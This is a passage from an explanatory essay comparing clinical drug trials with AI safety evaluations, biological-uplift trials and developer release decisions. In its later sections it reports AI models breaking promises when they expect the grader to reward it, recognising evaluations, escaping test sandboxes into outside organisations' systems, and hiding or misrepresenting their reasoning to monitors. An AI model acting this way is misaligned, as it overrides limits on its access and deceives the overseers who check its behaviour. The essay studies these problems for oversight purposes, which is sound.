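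But chance could also have contributed to AstraZeneca's approvals. Schuhmacher and colleagues count 17 first approvals for the company between 2006 and 2022, or one a year. If approvals came at random at that average rate, a company would get between two and nine in a given five-year period about 93% of the time. With around twenty companies of this size, one will sometimes have a run of successes by chance soon after a reorganisation, and that company is the most likely to publish an article about it.

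AstraZeneca's researchers also had an interest in the result. They finished the first review in 2011 but published it in 2014, while the company was resisting a $117 billion bid from Pfizer, and Krol noted that evidence of a better pipeline would help its case. The outside figures neither confirm nor refute the turnaround. From 2006 to 2022, AstraZeneca won approval for 13.2% of the ingredients it tested, which puts it twelfth of the 18 companies that Schuhmacher and colleagues compared. That average could result from a very bad start followed by a very good recovery, or from mediocre results throughout.

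The reform probably helped. The old rewards encouraged staff to advance poor candidates, and the study by Da Rin and colleagues suggests that such rewards have the same effect at other companies. But how much the reform helped is very uncertain, and how much the five questions contributed is even more uncertain. Filipova and colleagues observe that AstraZeneca changed its target selection, dose modelling, biomarkers, patient selection and safety testing at the same time.

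### What a required trial adds

AstraZeneca's lax decisions before 2010 wasted a great deal of money and led to few new products. Pangalos said the company was among the industry's leaders in the number of candidates it put into the clinic but among the worst in how many it launched. Between February 2006 and Patterson's interview, it lost four potential blockbusters in Phase III, for diabetes, stroke, blood clots and clogged arteries. One of them, Exanta, caused liver changes that the Phase II data had not predicted.

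AstraZeneca itself decided what counted as success at those stages, so its teams could count near-copies as progress and lower the dose when safety looked doubtful. Neither practice could satisfy the FDA, which required convincing pivotal trials in which the drug was both safe and effective at the same dose.

The approval requirement also limits the harm to patients when a company continues a delayed project. Guenzel and Liu estimated that, among drugs that reached the market, each month of delay from crowding raised reports of side effects by about 1%, which was not statistically significant. They did not check whether the delayed drugs were less effective.

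But the requirement did not make AstraZeneca disciplined. Its competitors faced the same regulator, and their Phase II pass rate was nearly twice as high. Sponsors have good reason to anticipate the FDA's decision, but a team whose bonus depends on this year's candidates has much less reason to worry about a decision eight or ten years away. The company changed course only after it had spent what Pangalos put at three or four billion dollars a year on research and had no new drugs to sell. If it could have sold its candidates after Phase II, it might have had many new products in 2010 and no obvious reason to find out which worked.

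## A randomised trial of AI help in a biology laboratory

Drug companies run large randomised trials because they cannot sell a drug without them. AI developers rarely test their models this way, but in the summer of 2025 a nonprofit called Active Site ran an evaluation that closely resembled a clinical trial. Active Site gave 153 people with almost no laboratory experience eight weeks to complete a series of biology tasks, and let about half of them use the best AI models of the time. It wanted to know whether AI could help an untrained person build a virus, and so perhaps a biological weapon. Researchers call this kind of help "uplift".

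AI models were already doing very well on written tests. OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on questions about solving laboratory problems in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. But a written test is a surrogate endpoint for success in the laboratory. Someone using a model that scores well may still contaminate the cells or miss errors in its advice.

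### How the trial worked

In the trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), most participants were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 participants to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The AI group could choose any current model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. For the internet-only group, the researchers blocked every AI tool they knew of, including the AI summaries in search engines.

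Both groups worked without human guidance in a fully equipped laboratory. The five tasks ranged from measuring small volumes of liquid to producing a harmless virus. Together they resembled the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence, but the researchers kept them separate and used low-risk materials. The primary endpoint was completing all three "core" tasks. Scoring left little room for judgement, because instruments measured the results and the researchers had set numerical thresholds for success.

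The trial had most of the safeguards of a good drug trial. The researchers registered their plan before the participants started, and the scientists who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from. The main analysis was by intention to treat. After the trial ended, the researchers lowered the threshold for one core task because they had supplied too little material for the original threshold to be realistic. But they made this change before they knew which group had done better, and they declared it.

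The participants inevitably knew whether they had AI. Those without it might have become discouraged and given up sooner, which would have made AI look more useful. This probably had little effect, since 64 people in each group attended nearly all the sessions.

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers that includes Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, helped fund the trial. Its members stood to benefit if the trial found no uplift. Hong and colleagues say that the funders advised on the design but had no authority over it. The Forum also had one representative on the advisory board that authorised publication. Even so, the trial was more independent than most drug trials, which the sponsor designs and runs.

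### What the researchers found

| Task completed | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks (primary endpoint) | 5% | 7% |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring small volumes | 82% | 78% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |

Only 4 of the 77 people with AI completed all three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut novices' chances by about three quarters or multiplied them by 2.6. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* points out that one or two lucky participants could have swung the result.

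The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant. The largest difference, in growing cells, became significant when the researchers counted only people who had attended nearly all the sessions (80% against 63%), but this analysis loses some of the protection against bias that random assignment provides. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who reaches a late step in a task has already passed the earlier ones.

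The researchers had not planned to combine the data from all five tasks, but did so after seeing how few people had succeeded. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This estimate uses far more of the data than a comparison based only on the nine people who completed the core tasks. A modest benefit from AI seems more likely than none.

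Novices gained much more from AI in a study of computer-based tasks than in the laboratory trial. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The two studies measured different skills, so their results are not directly comparable.

The laboratory result surprised many experts. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a survey of 77 people, including virologists, biosecurity experts and forecasters with a good record. Their median prediction was that 12% would complete the core tasks without AI and 27% with it. The researchers who ran the trial had expected even higher rates, about 19% and 40%, and had chosen its size accordingly. So few participants succeeded that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the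 odds. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that it was too small.

### When finding nothing counts as a pass

A drug trial that is too small usually hurts the sponsor, because the drug fails if the trial finds no significant effect. In an uplift trial, the developer hopes to find no effect, and can cite a result that is not statistically significant as a reason to release the model. A smaller trial is more likely to produce such a result, even if the model is dangerous.

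Suppose a trial has 76 people in each group, and 10% succeed both with and without AI. The observed difference is zero, but its 95% confidence interval extends in each direction by:

1.96 × √(0.1 × 0.9 / 76 + 0.1 × 0.9 / 76) ≈ 0.095, or about 10 percentage points.

The trial found no difference in success rates, but it cannot rule out that the model doubles a novice's chances. If 10% of novices succeed on their own, the true rate with AI could be nearly 20%. The interval for the ratio of the success rate with AI to the rate without it, which also allows for uncertainty about the rate without AI, runs from about 0.4 to 2.6.

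Some earlier studies were far smaller. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists two laboratory studies, one with 8 participants and one with 10. The smaller study, by Anthropic, found no evidence of uplift. But in a trial with four people in each group, even three successes with AI and none without it would not be statistically significant.

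*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which reports a 10-person pilot, argues that statistical significance is the wrong goal. Its reasoning is that nobody currently uses uplift studies to make a yes-or-no decision, so a rich description of how people work with AI is more useful. That is reasonable for a pilot, but a developer about to release a model does face a yes-or-no decision, and a description alone won't settle it.

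### A margin for harm

Drug trials can use a non-inferiority margin, as EyePoint did for its eye insert, to show that something is not too harmful. The CAP-IT trial, described in *DETECT-3B-Omni is Agnostic of Content and Demographics* (2026), used this method to test whether children with pneumonia need less of an antibiotic. The investigators decided beforehand to accept lower doses and shorter courses if these worsened the outcome by less than 8 percentage points. The observed difference was 0.1 points, with a 90% interval from −3.8 to 3.9. The whole interval was below 8, so the lower doses and shorter courses passed.

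An uplift trial could use the same rule. Before it starts, the researchers would choose the largest increase in dangerous ability they could accept. The model would pass only if the upper end of the interval were below that margin.

The table compares this rule with a test that passes any model without a significant effect. Under the table's assumptions, 10% of novices succeed without AI, a dangerous model raises this to 20%, and a harmless one leaves it unchanged. The margin is 10 points, and the percentages are approximate.

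| People in each group | Dangerous model passes if no significant effect is enough | Dangerous model passes with the margin | Harmless model passes with the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 76% | 2.5% | 32% |
| 76 | 59% | 2.5% | 54% |
| 300 | 7% | 2.5% | 98% |

Without a margin, a developer with a dangerous model does best by running a small trial. Adding a margin removes that advantage and means that even a harmless model often fails a small trial, so the developer has the same reason as a drug sponsor to pay for a large one.

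In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue that people running uplift studies should worry more about missing a danger than about raising a false alarm. They suggest a fivefold increase in success as an example of a margin, the smallest effect that would matter for safety. Hong's trial would rule out an increase that large, because its interval ended at 2.62, but it would not rule out a doubling. Hong and colleagues did not design the trial to rule out a given amount of harm, so choosing either margin now would be like choosing an endpoint after seeing the results.

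Estimates of the real danger could help set the margin. The forecasters in Parry's survey put the chance of a catastrophic outbreak caused by humans in 2028 at 0.3%. When asked to suppose that a new trial found success rates of 5% without AI and 25% with it, they raised their estimate to 0.7%. If they are right, setting a fivefold margin would mean accepting a model that roughly doubles the chance of a catastrophe, which seems far too lenient.

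A stricter margin requires a larger trial. If about 6% of novices succeed without AI, researchers would need roughly 330 people in each group to have a 90% chance of showing that a harmless model does not double that rate. Hong's trial cost $1.9 million, and even if the cost rose in proportion to the number of participants, the larger trial would cost about $8 million, well below Prasad and Makary's estimates for a pivotal drug trial.

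Margins are also useful in evaluations without human participants. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) examines whether models' safety scores change when developers connect them to different kinds of software. The researchers chose a margin of 2 percentage points, the smallest difference they thought could affect a decision to release a model. Only 4 of 12 comparisons showed that the scores differed by less than this margin. In the other 8, the scores differed by too much or the data were too imprecise to tell.

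Many other evaluations send a model a fixed set of risky requests and count its harmful answers, and these sets can also be too small. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that researchers need about 3,700 requests per model for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in harmful answers from 1% to 0.5%. None of the eight test sets it examined was large enough. A smaller set can still show that one model's rate is low. If a model gives no harmful answers to 520 requests, its true rate on requests of that kind is probably below 0.6%. Extra requests also cost much less than extra people, so developers have little excuse for making these tests too small.

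### New models before the results

A drug usually stays the same during a trial and after approval, but AI models change much faster. Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, notes in an article published by METR that companies launched four new frontier models during the trial. Active Site gave participants access to two of these as they came out, one only days before the trial ended. The trial therefore tested a changing mixture of models. Its results appeared in February 2026, six months after the last session.

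A new trial might find more uplift. In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans reported on the AI group's conversations and laboratory notebooks in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* The original study had recorded that 56 people asked for the right materials for one core task, but the new analysis found that only 29 went on to use a plan that could have worked, and 12 of those succeeded. Poor advice from the models may therefore explain some of the failures that looked like a lack of practical skill. Newer models no longer make several of the mistakes that Rodriguez and colleagues found.

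Righetti proposes running large trials about twice a year. Developers typically have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, so they would give each model quick written tests and use the trials to check whether those tests still predict what people can do in a laboratory. Righetti accepts that this works only if the developer can tighten a model's safeguards after release and the risk in the meantime is tolerable. A developer cannot take back a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) after publishing them.

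Vaccaro and colleagues would use past trials to predict a new model's uplift from its written test scores. This would be quick, but the prediction would depend on very few trials, all with older models. The relationship between scores and uplift could also fail to hold for a model with new abilities, just as the relationship between cholesterol and heart attacks failed to hold for torcetrapib.

### Models that recognise a test

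Drug trials blind patients and doctors, but the drug itself needs no blinding because its chemistry is the same whether or not anyone is measuring its effects. An AI model's behaviour, however, can depend on what it has learned about tests and how people score them.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studied unfinished versions of OpenAI's o3 that had received no safety training. Developers train such models partly by reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores the model's answers and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. A model might learn to do what its developers want, or to do whatever it predicts the grader will reward. Both produce the same behaviour as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

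To separate them, the researchers made two copies of an early version and two of a late one. They trained one copy of each version on invented documents describing a grader that rewarded finishing a task by any means, while OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty. They trained the other copy on documents describing the reverse. They then gave each copy a programming task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, even though it needed the tool to finish.

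The late version broke its promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task, but only 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For the early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. A developer who tested only the late copy that had learned that honesty was rewarded would have seen it nearly always keep its promise, but would not have seen how it would behave if it expected a different reward or no grader at all.

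Højmark and colleagues found a similar pattern in a test that gave the models an incentive to falsify reports. Their results in ordinary programming tasks were more mixed, and they cannot rule out that another difference between the sets of documents affected the models. The versions they tested also differ from the o3 that OpenAI released. But the experiment shows that a good score can depend on what a model has learned about the grader.

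Models are also getting better at telling when they are being tested. The UK government's AI Security Institute asked two Anthropic models after an interaction whether it had been an evaluation. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 identified evaluations 45.5% of the time, up from 12.5% for the earlier Opus 4.5. But Opus 4.6 mentioned being evaluated without being asked only 2.3% of the time, down from 11.0%. A developer who counted only these unprompted remarks would have wrongly concluded that the newer model recognised evaluations less often.

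A model that recognises a test does not necessarily change its behaviour. Recognition probably mattered little in Hong's trial, where novices asked for help in their own words over eight weeks and the models' errors look like ordinary mistakes. It matters more in tests of honesty or obedience, because a model that behaves well only when observed would pass them.

### Harms that researchers can count

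Some harms from AI are as easy to measure as a drug's side effects. Liu, Sweet and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 2,379 university students, described in *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*. Among sections of the same course, access to an AI tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations, enough to move an average student to about the 36th percentile. Grades matter to students in themselves, and the researchers had them by the end of the course.

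The outcome that matters for biological weapons is an attack, but researchers cannot ethically let one happen, so they count the novices who complete harmless tasks instead. Hong and colleagues note that their participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the tasks into one project, so success in the trial is still a long way from a working weapon. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest checking whether performance on a safe task predicts performance on similar safe tasks. Their example of a strong enough prediction explains just over a quarter of the variation between results, which leaves a lot of room for error when researchers extend it to a task they cannot test.

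Loss of human control means that an AI system acts against people's wishes and nobody can correct it or shut it down. Researchers could not safely use this as a trial endpoint, because a trial that recorded even one real, large-scale case might have caused the disaster it was meant to prevent. They can count smaller failures, such as broken promises or cheating on programming tests, but these are surrogates, and unlike LDL cholesterol, they have no outcome trials to support them. No outcome trial can show how many broken promises in a test correspond to a given risk of losing control.

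## Release decisions made by AI developers

AI developers have no outcome trials for the worst harms, so they decide which models to release using weaker evidence and rules they wrote themselves. On 9 November 2026, Anthropic released a new model after judging that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to design a new biological weapon. Everyone can use Claude Fable 5.2, the version with biology and cybersecurity safeguards. Claude Mythos 5.2 is the same model with looser safeguards, and organisations have to apply for access, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

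### The threshold for new weapons

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy contains capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the company promises particular safeguards. Two of them concern chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, the September predecessor of Mythos 5.2, defines both. (A system card is the report that a developer publishes with a new model.)

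A model reaches the lower threshold, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make and use a known type of weapon with catastrophic potential. It reaches the higher threshold, CB-2, if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that currently limits the development of new weapons. A well-resourced team with such a model could take a new weapon from design to use without recruiting one of the world's few leading specialists.

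Anthropic is not sure that its models have reached the CB-1 threshold, but it treats them as if they had. It was also unsure whether Mythos 5.1 had reached the CB-2 threshold, but in that case it concluded that the model had not.

Crossing CB-2 would not automatically have blocked the release. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, the policy has since February 2026 committed Anthropic to at least a package of protections called ASL-3 when a model reaches either weapons threshold. The package includes automatic filters on conversations, controls on who can bypass them, and security against theft. Anthropic already applied protections of this kind because of CB-1. The policy also recommends that, at certain thresholds, all developers give a "strong argument" that catastrophic harm won't become significantly more likely. Anthropic promises to promote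 this recommendation, but it does not promise to follow it regardless of what its competitors do.

The company has also restricted access to some advanced biology research on Mythos 5, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, although it judged that none had reached the CB-2 threshold. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* points out that developers make many of their real decisions in this grey area below a threshold, and proposes warning levels based on how far a model removes particular obstacles to making a weapon.

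### How Anthropic weighed the evidence

For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic relied partly on an exercise in which teams used the model for 16 hours on a difficult scientific problem, involving either bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) or rare-earth metals. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the main results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished in time without the model.

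No report has scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the best one came from a team of bacteriophage experts. The model also often made errors of judgement, such as overestimating the novelty of small changes to existing work. Anthropic gave these weaknesses more weight than the time saved. That fits the definition of CB-2, since a model can save experts two weeks without replacing them. But the time saved is only an estimate, and a control group like the one in Hong's trial would have measured it directly.

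The evidence on Mythos 5.1 had been harder to reconcile. Five teams, each with a biologist and an expert in using language models, had to protect a crop from an engineered disease. Two of the biologists specialised in plant diseases. Their teams scored slightly higher overall, but the graders could not reliably tell them from the others, and the best team without a specialist beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Frontier Design Group, which ran the exercise with Anthropic, concluded that the non-specialists had largely overcome their lack of expertise.

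Five teams are far too few to tell whether the model can substitute for experts, although the result seems to point that way. Even if the specialists had taken the top two places, that would happen by chance one time in ten. The specialists were also ordinary researchers with doctorates, whereas CB-2 concerns world-leading ones.

Experts who tried to plan attacks with Mythos 5.1 also disagreed. They rated its help from 0, for nothing beyond a textbook or a simple web search, to 4, for the insights of a world-leading expert. Two chemists found it comparable to a knowledgeable expert, but a third gave it 0. The biologists' median score was 2. None of the experts gave it a 4, which supports Anthropic's conclusion. Reviewers also found errors of a factor of ten or more and doses that the model had guessed. Users who knew the subject could catch these mistakes, but others tended to carry them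 forward, so users still needed the expertise that the model was supposed to replace.

Anthropic set numerical benchmarks for some of its tests of CB-1. On two long virology tasks, for example, it considered any score above 0.80 notable, and Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87. Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews each of Anthropic's system cards, complains that nobody knows what higher number would have triggered CB-2. He agrees that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2, and thinks Anthropic usually decides well. But he describes the process as gathering a lot of data and then going by "vibes", and doubts that it would predict a sudden jump in ability.

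A drug sponsor that named no primary endpoint would be just as free to decide afterwards which results mattered. Anthropic may have used that freedom sensibly in November, but outsiders can't check whether it would have accepted a worse result.

### Four similar judgements in five months

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, from 22 September, relies heavily on a comparison with Mythos 5.1, released three weeks earlier. The two models differed only modestly, and Opus 5.5 had not improved on several of the weaknesses that kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. Anthropic had compared Mythos 5.1 with Mythos 5 in much the same way. But in June it called its decision on Mythos 5 "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models, and said that without safeguards Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

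| Model | Release in 2026 | Anthropic's view of CB-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 9 June | Not crossed, but much less clear than before |
| Mythos 5.1 | 1 September | Not crossed; modest gains over Mythos 5 |
| Opus 5.5 | 22 September | Not crossed; modest differences from Mythos 5.1 |
| Mythos 5.2 | 9 November | Not crossed |

Comparing each model with the last is efficient, but small increases add up. If each of three successive models were 15% more capable than the one before, the last would be 52% more capable than the model that preceded all three (1.15³ ≈ 1.52), though no single increase would look alarming. Statisticians worry about a similar problem in non-inferiority trials. A new drug can be slightly worse than the last and still pass, and after several rounds the latest drug may be little better than a placebo. The usual remedy is to compare every new drug with the same fixed standard.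 For CB-2, that would mean testing each model against the same leading specialists.

Mowshowitz disagrees with Anthropic about a different threshold, for models that dramatically speed up research, including AI research. In September, Anthropic said Mythos 5.1 had not crossed it because the company had not seen a sustained doubling in the pace of its AI progress that it could attribute to AI, and because the model was not close to replacing its researchers. A few days before the November release, METR estimated that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. This estimate does not rule out a doubling, though Anthropic's second reason may still hold.

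### What outsiders could check

Anthropic ran most of the tests of Mythos 5.1 itself, but Frontier Design Group, independent graders and several companies that helped build the tests saw parts of the biology evidence. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* criticises Anthropic for using few experts and not having a third party check its conclusion on CB-2.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names Frontier Design and METR among the model's outside evaluators. METR had access for ten business days and tested only how the model might affect AI research (METR, 2026). It did not check whether Anthropic had complied with its thresholds. METR drafted the summary for the system card, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final text. METR and the UK's AI Security Institute both tested Mythos 5.2, but Anthropic reports their work under AI research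 and alignment, not biology.

Outsiders with enough access can find mistakes. In May 2026, METR reviewed the AI research section of a risk report that Anthropic had published in February. It found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a negative one. In late April, Anthropic had given its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a governance body it created, the power to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and approve the reviewers. But unlike the FDA, which decides whether a drug can be sold, these reviewers can only criticise Anthropic's decision.

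### Changes to the rules

Anthropic reworded CB-2 on 26 May 2026, two weeks before it released Mythos 5. Previously, a model crossed the threshold if it could significantly help threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing, to make and use weapons far more damaging than past catastrophes such as COVID-19. A model now has to substitute for scarce expertise. Anthropic said the revision would "better track the threat model of concern". In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz objects that the new version is narrower because it ignores other ways a model could help.

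The timing of the change is a concern because Anthropic probably already had some results for Mythos 5, since it generally tests several versions of a model during training. Its statement that Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers is also close to the wording of the old definition. However, the old threshold required far greater damage than the new one, so Mythos 5 would not necessarily have crossed it. Anthropic also published the change with the edits marked, which many investigators don't do when they switch a trial's outcomes.

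In 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards because it could not rule out that the model had reached the lower weapons threshold of the time, according to a summary of Anthropic's *System card* (2025). Version 3.0 of the policy, from 24 February 2026, changed what the thresholds require. It kept those safeguards as a firm commitment but turned some of the company's other commitments into recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic argued that if it paused alone, less careful developers could take the lead.

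OpenAI had made a similar change in April 2025, when it revised its Preparedness Framework to say that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. It promised to announce any such adjustment and to check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk. In February, OpenAI had said its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats, which would put them at the framework's "High" level. In July it treated its ChatGPT agent as High in biology and released it with extra safeguards.

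The argument about competitors has some merit, because a pause by one company does little good if another releases an equally dangerous model a month later. Drug companies rarely face this problem. The FDA can refuse to approve a drug if its maker skips a trial, so companies gain nothing by skipping one.

### OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind-6

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. A model at the High capability level needs adequate safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level also needs them during development. A group of staff reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, and the company's leaders decide.

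On 30 October 2026, OpenAI published safety results for GPT-Rosalind-6, a model for work such as medicinal chemistry and genomics. The *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) covers all three areas and includes eight biology and chemistry tests. Some measure knowledge or skill at troubleshooting experiments, and others involve tasks such as predicting whether a coronavirus can enter cells. One test concerns the shells of a virus used in gene therapy, as did a test that Anthropic used for CB-2. OpenAI's safeguards include technical protections and "trust-based access". As with Mythos 5.2, the developer set the rules, tested the model and chose who could use it.

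### Outcomes other than abandonment

A drug sponsor can seek approval for a narrower group of patients, but an AI developer has many more ways to avoid abandoning a product.

| Outcome | Example |
|---|---|
| Release with standard protections | Claude Sonnet 4 (2025) |
| Release with extra safeguards | Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 |
| Access for approved users | Claude Mythos 5.2 |
| Internal use only | Anthropic's "Model 2" |
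| Withdrawal, then return | Claude Fable 5 |
| Abandonment because of a safety evaluation | None of the models discussed here |

Restricted access can be a step towards wider release. In April 2026 Anthropic published a system card for Claude Mythos Preview without making the model generally available, the first time it had done so, according to *Claude Mythos Preview*. Two months later it released a more capable model, Fable 5, to everyone. Fable 5's safeguards pass questions on some topics to an older model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions and that the safeguards sometimes caught harmless requests.

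According to SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*, American officials then raised concerns about how robust Fable 5's safeguards were, and the Commerce Department reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to bar foreign nationals from the model. Anthropic withdrew it worldwide. The department later lifted its restrictions, and Anthropic restored access. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works to prevent engineered pandemics, criticises the government for acting through informal talks, with no established process for such decisions.

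Developers can also change a model's safeguards after release. In August, Anthropic changed Fable 5's safeguards so that they blocked about 85% fewer biology requests, Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*. The company wanted fewer false alarms but still blocked sensitive work in fields such as virology. Harmless requests are hard to separate from sensitive ones. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* gives the example of captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed by studying snake venom.

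The safety results published at launch can therefore go out of date while the model keeps its name. SecureBio has begun to test for this with 542 biology prompts, some hazardous and some harmless. Most models' scores barely moved between early October and early November 2026, but the share of harmless prompts that one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37% to 57% (*Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance*, 2026). That change was probably good for users, but a developer could loosen restrictions on hazardous requests just as easily.

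None of these examples includes an abandoned model, but developers may have abandoned some. AI has no equivalent of ClinicalTrials.gov, so a company could drop a model during training without any public record. Developers may also retrain a model that does badly in a safety test and release the improved version. A chemist who changes a drug's molecule has a new drug and must restart its trials, but an AI developer can retrain a model and repeat the tests within days or weeks.

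### Models that stay inside the company

Anthropic revealed Model 2 in August 2026 and had no plans to release it. The model is more capable than Mythos 5, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). Unlike a shelved drug, which is harmless as long as nobody takes it, an unreleased model can still write code, run experiments and operate other computers for the company that built it.

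An AI model can do harm even during a safety test. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and then got into the live systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Anthropic reviewed its own records and found three cases in which a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to an outside organisation's systems (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*). Unlike volunteers in a Phase I drug trial, these organisations had not agreed to take the risk.

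Internal safeguards can also fail through neglect. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's contractors used its models for eleven months without the filters meant to block help with biological weapons. Theft is another danger, because anyone who stole a model's weights could run it without the developer's filters.

On 24 November, Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that the two companies had models far more powerful than those they had released. More than two dozen sources told her that many employees no longer believed these models could be released safely. In internal tests, the models had been difficult or impossible to control. Some had hidden their reasoning or written a misleading account of it for the people monitoring them. Employees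 disagreed about whether researchers could fix this, and some wanted the companies to stop training new models.

Anonymous interviews cannot show how many employees share these fears, and the most worried employees may be the most willing to talk to a journalist. But the companies did not dismiss the problem in their replies. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt its own interests. It also said it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security.

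Some people propose that companies keep their most capable models internal and give outsiders access only through products for particular fields. This would prevent some misuse by the public, but not theft or harm from a model that its developer cannot control. The company would also keep much of the benefit, because it could still use the model for research and to build its successors. Mills reports that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. A ban on sales gives a drug company a strong reason to stop development, because it earns nothing from a drug it cannot sell, but a ban on release gives an AI developer a much weaker reason to stop.

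### A proposed limit on capability

OpenAI has proposed rules that would apply before a model becomes too capable, not only when a company wants to release it. Its leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called on 30 November for developers to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). The limits would change over time, and a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

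They suggested measuring ability by perplexity, an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Perplexity describes how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and, at each point, gives a probability to every word that could come next. Then:

perplexity = 1 / (the geometric mean of the probabilities it gave to the words that actually came next).

A model that always gave the correct word a probability of 1 in 8 would have a perplexity of 8. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit on ability would be a minimum perplexity. Developers could agree on that number in advance, which they cannot easily do for a threshold like CB-2. But perplexity is a surrogate for what a model can do.

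Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. For example, a developer might train a model to predict ordinary text slightly worse without reducing its ability to write software or plan an attack.

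Kaplan also warned that the limit would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model much better at completing tasks without making it better at predicting text. A developer at the limit could use it to keep making its model more capable. In the experiment by Højmark and colleagues, versions of the model from later in a reinforcement learning run were more likely to do whatever they believed the grader rewarded. A limit on perplexity alone could therefore encourage training that makes a model's good behaviour in safety tests harder to trust.

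## Proposals for government approval of AI models

Developers can abandon a limit they agreed among themselves if no law enforces it. Members of the US Congress have proposed letting the government block dangerous models, and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before release, as American law does for drugs. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had already recommended an "FDA for AI" to Congress in 2023, and *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) examined whether the comparison works. Daniel Carpenter had previously written a history of drug regulation at the FDA.

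### Testing combined with a veto

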